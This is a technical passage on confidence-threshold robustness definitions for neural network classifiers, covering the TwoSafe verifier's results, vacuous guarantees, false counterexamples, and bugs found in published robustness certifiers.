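The upper limit implies that an answer with a probability above t must have a class confidence above ln(t/(1 − t)). The converse is true only for two classes. For example, scores of 2.3, 0 and 0 give a class confidence of 2.3, above the 2.20 needed for 90%, but a softmax probability of only 83%. With n classes, a class confidence above ln(t/(1 − t)) + ln(n − 1) guarantees a probability above t.

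| Threshold t | Gap that every answer above t has | Gap that guarantees t with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.60 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.79 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 9.10 |

The two scales also behave differently on networks with large scores. On the largest MNIST network in the VHAGaR experiments, the bound for L-infinity changes of up to 0.05 was 25% of a maximum of 147, or roughly 37. With ten classes, a gap of 37 means a softmax probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 100%. The asymmetric definition therefore does not hold for that network at any threshold a user would plausibly choose, even though three quarters of the confidence scale lies above VHAGaR's bound.

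### A threshold on both inputs

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues introduced a symmetric definition:

if p(x) > t and p(x′) > t, then x and x′ get the same class

They give the example of a dog that a network classifies correctly with 95% confidence. Changing a few pixels makes the network answer "cat" with 60% confidence. At a threshold of 80%, the asymmetric definition counts this as a failure, but the symmetric definition does not, because a user who rejects every answer below the threshold would reject the wrong answer.

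A network that satisfies the asymmetric definition at some threshold also satisfies the symmetric one at that threshold and every higher one. The reverse is false, as Athavale and colleagues show with a classifier that takes a single number x. It scores class A as x and class B as 0, so it answers A when x is zero or more. The threshold is 75%, and a perturbation can shift x by up to 1.5.

- An answer reaches 75% only if x is at least ln 3, about 1.10, or at most −1.10. These two regions are 2.20 apart, so no permitted shift leads from one to the other, and the symmetric definition holds.
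- The input 1.1 belongs to A with just over 75%. A shift of 1.5 takes it to −0.4, which belongs to B with 60%, so the asymmetric definition fails.

A non-robust input can be as far as 1.5 from the boundary, where this classifier's confidence is 81.8%. If confidence is required both before and after the perturbation, the highest level both inputs can reach is 67.9%, when they lie on opposite sides of the boundary at 0.75 and −0.75. The lowest safe threshold is therefore 81.8% for the asymmetric guarantee and 67.9% for the symmetric one.

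The weaker guarantee still allows an attacker to prevent a correct answer. For example, the network may label a perturbed image of a dog "cat" with 60% confidence, and the user may then reject the label. Where rejecting an answer can itself be harmful, as it might be in a car that has to react at once, the asymmetric definition is safer.

### A classifier that can decline to answer

The idea of ignoring rejected answers is older than the symmetric definition. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson added an extra output, written ⊥, for inputs that the classifier declines to classify. For every two inputs at most ε apart, they require that

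both inputs get the same class, or at least one of them gets ⊥

If a classifier gives ⊥ whenever its softmax probability is t or lower, this condition is the same as the symmetric definition at threshold t. Leino and colleagues instead made the cut-off depend on how fast the scores can change. Let K_i be an upper limit on the change in the score y_i per unit of change in the input. If class j has the highest score, the score of ⊥ is

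y_⊥ = max [ y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε ], where i runs over all classes except j

This is the most that any other class's score could gain on the top class's score within a distance of ε. If the top class's score is higher than y_⊥, no perturbation within ε can change the predicted class, so the network returns that class. Otherwise it returns ⊥.

To guarantee the condition for inputs ε apart, Leino and colleagues only need to put ε/2 into the formula. The midpoint of two such inputs is at most ε/2 from each. If the network answers both inputs, the midpoint must have the same class as each of them, so their classes must be equal. In the single-number example, K is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. With ε = 1.5, the network declines to answer from −0.75 to 0.75, the same cut-off that the symmetric definition gives.

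A correctly built network of this kind has no failing pairs, so a search can find one only if the construction or the code contains an error.

### Maximizing the smaller of the two confidences

Nobody appears to have published a search for the most confident symmetric failure. The objective for such a search can be derived from the definition, but it remains untested.

In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) turn a condition on two inputs into a single number that is negative exactly when the pair breaks the condition. They replace "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum. They do this for the condition of Leino and colleagues so that ordinary verifiers can check it.

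The same step works for class confidence. A symmetric failure at level d consists of an input x in class c and a permitted variant x′ in a different class k, where C(x, c) and C(x′, k) are both above d. Both are above d exactly when the smaller one is. The highest level at which the network fails is therefore the answer to this problem:

maximize min( C(x, c), C(x′, k) ) over all x, all permitted x′ and all pairs of different classes c and k

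The original search maximizes the first confidence and requires only that the class change. In the two-pixel example, where the perturbation blackens the first pixel, the two objectives lead to different images:

| Image (a, b) | Confidence in "light" before | Confidence in "dark" after | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.45) | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.25) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
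| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The worst image for Problem 2 is (1, 0.5), but the network's class scores tie on the blackened version, so this pair gives the new search no useful bound. The best image for the new search is (1, 0), which gives a bound of 1 instead of 3. These bounds correspond to softmax probabilities of 73% and 95%.

The hyper-adversarial attack would need only a few changes. For a symmetric failure at a fixed threshold t, the cap on the target class's lead could rise to ln(t/(1 − t)) + ln(n − 1), which guarantees that the perturbed copy also passes the threshold. To find the highest level instead, each step could follow the gradient of whichever confidence is currently smaller. The steps would have to be small where the two are nearly equal, or the search would keep switching between them. The only new requirement for the exact solver would be that the target class also lead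 by at least δ on the perturbed copy, which is still a set of linear constraints.

Any pair that such a search found would count under both definitions. If the smaller of the pair's two confidences is 4, the unperturbed input is non-robust and has a confidence of at least 4, so 4 is also a lower bound for Problem 2. The results of the VHAGaR experiments cannot be reused as lower bounds under the definition that requires confidence both before and after the perturbation, because the network may have been barely confident about the perturbed copies.

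Attacks on single inputs already use half of this objective. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains a classifier to have low confidence on adversarial examples, so that a threshold rejects them. To test the classifier, it uses PGD to maximize the classifier's confidence on the perturbed image, accepting a step only if it raises the confidence and otherwise reducing the step size. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) describes a similar attack, which searches for images that the classifier accepts but misclassifies. It also describes an attack that lowers confidence until the classifier rejects the image, a harm that the symmetric definition ignores. In all these attacks the original image is fixed, so its confidence is constant and the attack optimizes only the perturbed copy.

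### How TwoSafe looks for a proof

TwoSafe, the verifier that Athavale and colleagues built in 2026, can check both definitions. It represents sets of inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, and each direction has a multiplier that can take any value from −1 to 1. Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another exactly, but a ReLU that may be active or inactive does not, so TwoSafe adds a direction to cover the error.

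These errors make the calculated range too wide. In one of their examples, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The output never exceeds 2, but the zonotope allows values up to 3.

TwoSafe tracks three zonotopes together, for the original input, the perturbed input and the difference between them. The starting sets must contain every permitted pair and no others. For an input between 0 and 1 and a largest change of 0.1, Athavale and colleagues write

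x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the multipliers. The shared multiplier e₁ moves the pair through the range, while e₂ and e₃ move the two inputs apart by at most 0.1. A simpler method would let x cover the whole range and add up to 0.1 to get x′. But x′ could then reach 1.1, and the verifier might report failures on inputs that cannot occur.

After the last layer, TwoSafe solves a linear program for each pair of different classes to check whether one could win for x and the other for x′. The winner for x must lead by at least ln(t/(1 − t)). The winner for x′ must lead by the same amount under the symmetric definition, or by zero under the asymmetric one. If this is impossible for every pair, the set is safe. If the program returns a possible failure, TwoSafe runs the network on both inputs to see whether the failure is real. If neither check is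 conclusive, TwoSafe splits the set and repeats the process on the parts.

TwoSafe splits the ranges of the multipliers, which leaves a small overlap between the parts and loses no pairs. If it instead put the inputs below 0.5 in one part and those above 0.5 in the other, a pair of 0.49 and 0.51 would be in neither.

### Proofs and one real counterexample

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The table covers a particle classifier from CERN with 16 inputs and 80 ReLUs, an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, and a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs that recognizes activities such as walking from sensor readings. "No answer" means that TwoSafe ran out of time or memory.

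| Network | Largest change per input | Threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.001 | 70% | no answer | no answer |
| Particles | 0.001 | 80% | no answer | proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 90% | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| Collision avoidance | 0.001 | 60% | no answer | proved, 115 min |
| Collision avoidance | 0.001 | 70% | proved, 112 min | proved, 106 min |
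| Collision avoidance | 0.001 | 99% | proved, 3 min | proved, 2 min |
| Activities | 0.001 | 60% | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 60% | no answer | counterexample, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 70% | no answer | no answer |
| Activities | 0.01 | 80% | no answer | no answer |
| Activities | 0.01 | 90% | no answer | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 99% | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7 s |

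A network's size does not reliably predict how hard the proof will be. The activity network is the largest of the three, but TwoSafe proved the results for it without splitting, perhaps because the network's training favoured small weights. The collision-avoidance network needed 168,798 splits for the symmetric proof at a threshold of 60% and 2,838 at 99%. A higher threshold leaves fewer inputs to cover, which usually makes the proof easier.

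The counterexample on the activity network is a pair of inputs whose readings differ by at most 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1. The network assigns them to different activities, each with more than 60% confidence. The pair is also a counterexample for the asymmetric question at 60%, on which TwoSafe ran out of memory, because every symmetric failure is also an asymmetric one.

For changes of up to 0.01, this network's lowest safe threshold therefore lies between 60% and 90% in the symmetric case and between 60% and 99% in the asymmetric case. A search that maximized the smaller confidence could raise the lower end of the symmetric range. For example, a pair with confidences of 72% and 75% would show that a symmetric threshold of 70% is unsafe.

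Athavale and colleagues did not compare TwoSafe with VHAGaR, but a comparison would be possible because TwoSafe's linear programs use the gap between scores. TwoSafe's asymmetric proof for the activity network at 0.001 and 60% rules out any non-robust input with a class confidence of 0.41 or more. If VHAGaR's attack found such an input on the same network, either TwoSafe or VHAGaR would have to contain an error.

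### Guarantees that cover no inputs

A network satisfies all of these definitions if none of its answers reaches the confidence threshold. In the two-pixel example, the network has a highest confidence of 4 and fails the asymmetric definition at a threshold of 60%. Dividing every score by ten changes none of its answers but lowers its highest confidence to 0.4, or 59.9% as a softmax probability, so the network then passes.

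The problem can arise with real networks. The 100-neuron MNIST network in the VHAGaR experiments had a highest class confidence of about 3.3, which corresponds to a softmax probability of at most 96.4%. Proving it robust at 99% would be easy but useless, because no input reaches that confidence. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged this risk in 2024, but argued that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that other research deals with matching confidence to accuracy.

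A single input above the confidence threshold is enough to show that an asymmetric guarantee is not vacuous. TwoSafe looks for one by running the network on the centres of its zonotopes. It found one for every network except the collision-avoidance network, so the proofs for that network may be vacuous, especially at the 99% threshold. A gradient search for the most confident input would be a stronger test. It would need only the first term of the hyper-adversarial attack's loss, since no perturbation is involved.

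For a symmetric guarantee, a search would have to find confident inputs in at least two classes, because a failure involves two confident answers in different classes. In the two-pixel example, confidence in "light" can reach 98%, but confidence in "dark" never exceeds 73%, even on a completely black image. At a threshold of 80%, the symmetric definition therefore holds for any perturbation, even one that replaces the whole image.

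### Counterexamples that are not real

The false counterexamples from the 2024 tool arose because it replaced softmax with a lower limit. Athavale and colleagues proved that with n classes this limit can be too low by at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus a small error from approximating a curve with straight lines. The main term is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To prove a three-class network robust at 90%, the tool has to check it at 73%, and a counterexample it returns may have any confidence above 73%.

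For a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the tool reported that changing only a person's ethnicity could alter an answer given with 99% confidence. When the researchers ran the network on the reported input, its actual confidence was 96.9%, so the failure was real but occurred at a lower confidence than reported. The tool also proved that the network is fair above 99.9%, which leaves only the levels between 96.9% and 99.9% undecided.

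The results were worse on CERN's particle classifier, which has five classes. The older tool reported an asymmetric counterexample at each of the four thresholds from 60% to 90%, always within two seconds, and Athavale and colleagues marked all of them as false.

### Searches that exposed false certificates

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and certify an answer that is not robust. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found such errors in the program that Leino and colleagues published with their method.

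One error concerned ties. When the program computed the score of ⊥, it should have left out only the winning class, but it also left out every class tied with the winner. If all the scores were equal, no class remained, the score of ⊥ became minus infinity, and the program certified the answer as robust to changes of any size, even though the slightest change to the input could break the tie and change the answer.

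To show that an attacker could exploit this, Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to change inputs to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks until all the scores were zero. The search moves the input freely, like the hyper-adversarial attack, but it lowers the class confidence to zero instead of maximizing it. An input of all zeros would also produce the tie in these networks because they have no constant terms, but the gradient search works for other networks too.

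Another error made the limits K too small when a layer had very small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust to changes within a Euclidean distance of 1.58. Attacks found successful perturbations within that distance for 8,682 of the images the program had certified.

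Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct, but the proof assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for failures caused by rounding. The search starts from a test image, crosses the nearest decision boundary with an attack, and repeatedly halves the distance back. For all three networks tested, it found pairs in which the certifier accepts one input and the network gives the other a different class. The inputs in each pair were at most about two millionths apart. At commonly used distances, PGD found no failures among the certified test images.

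Murray then altered the networks as an attacker might, adding huge constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but amplify the rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 images. PGD found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates, as well as to 204 for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. PGD can miss counterexamples, so the true number of false certificates may be higher.
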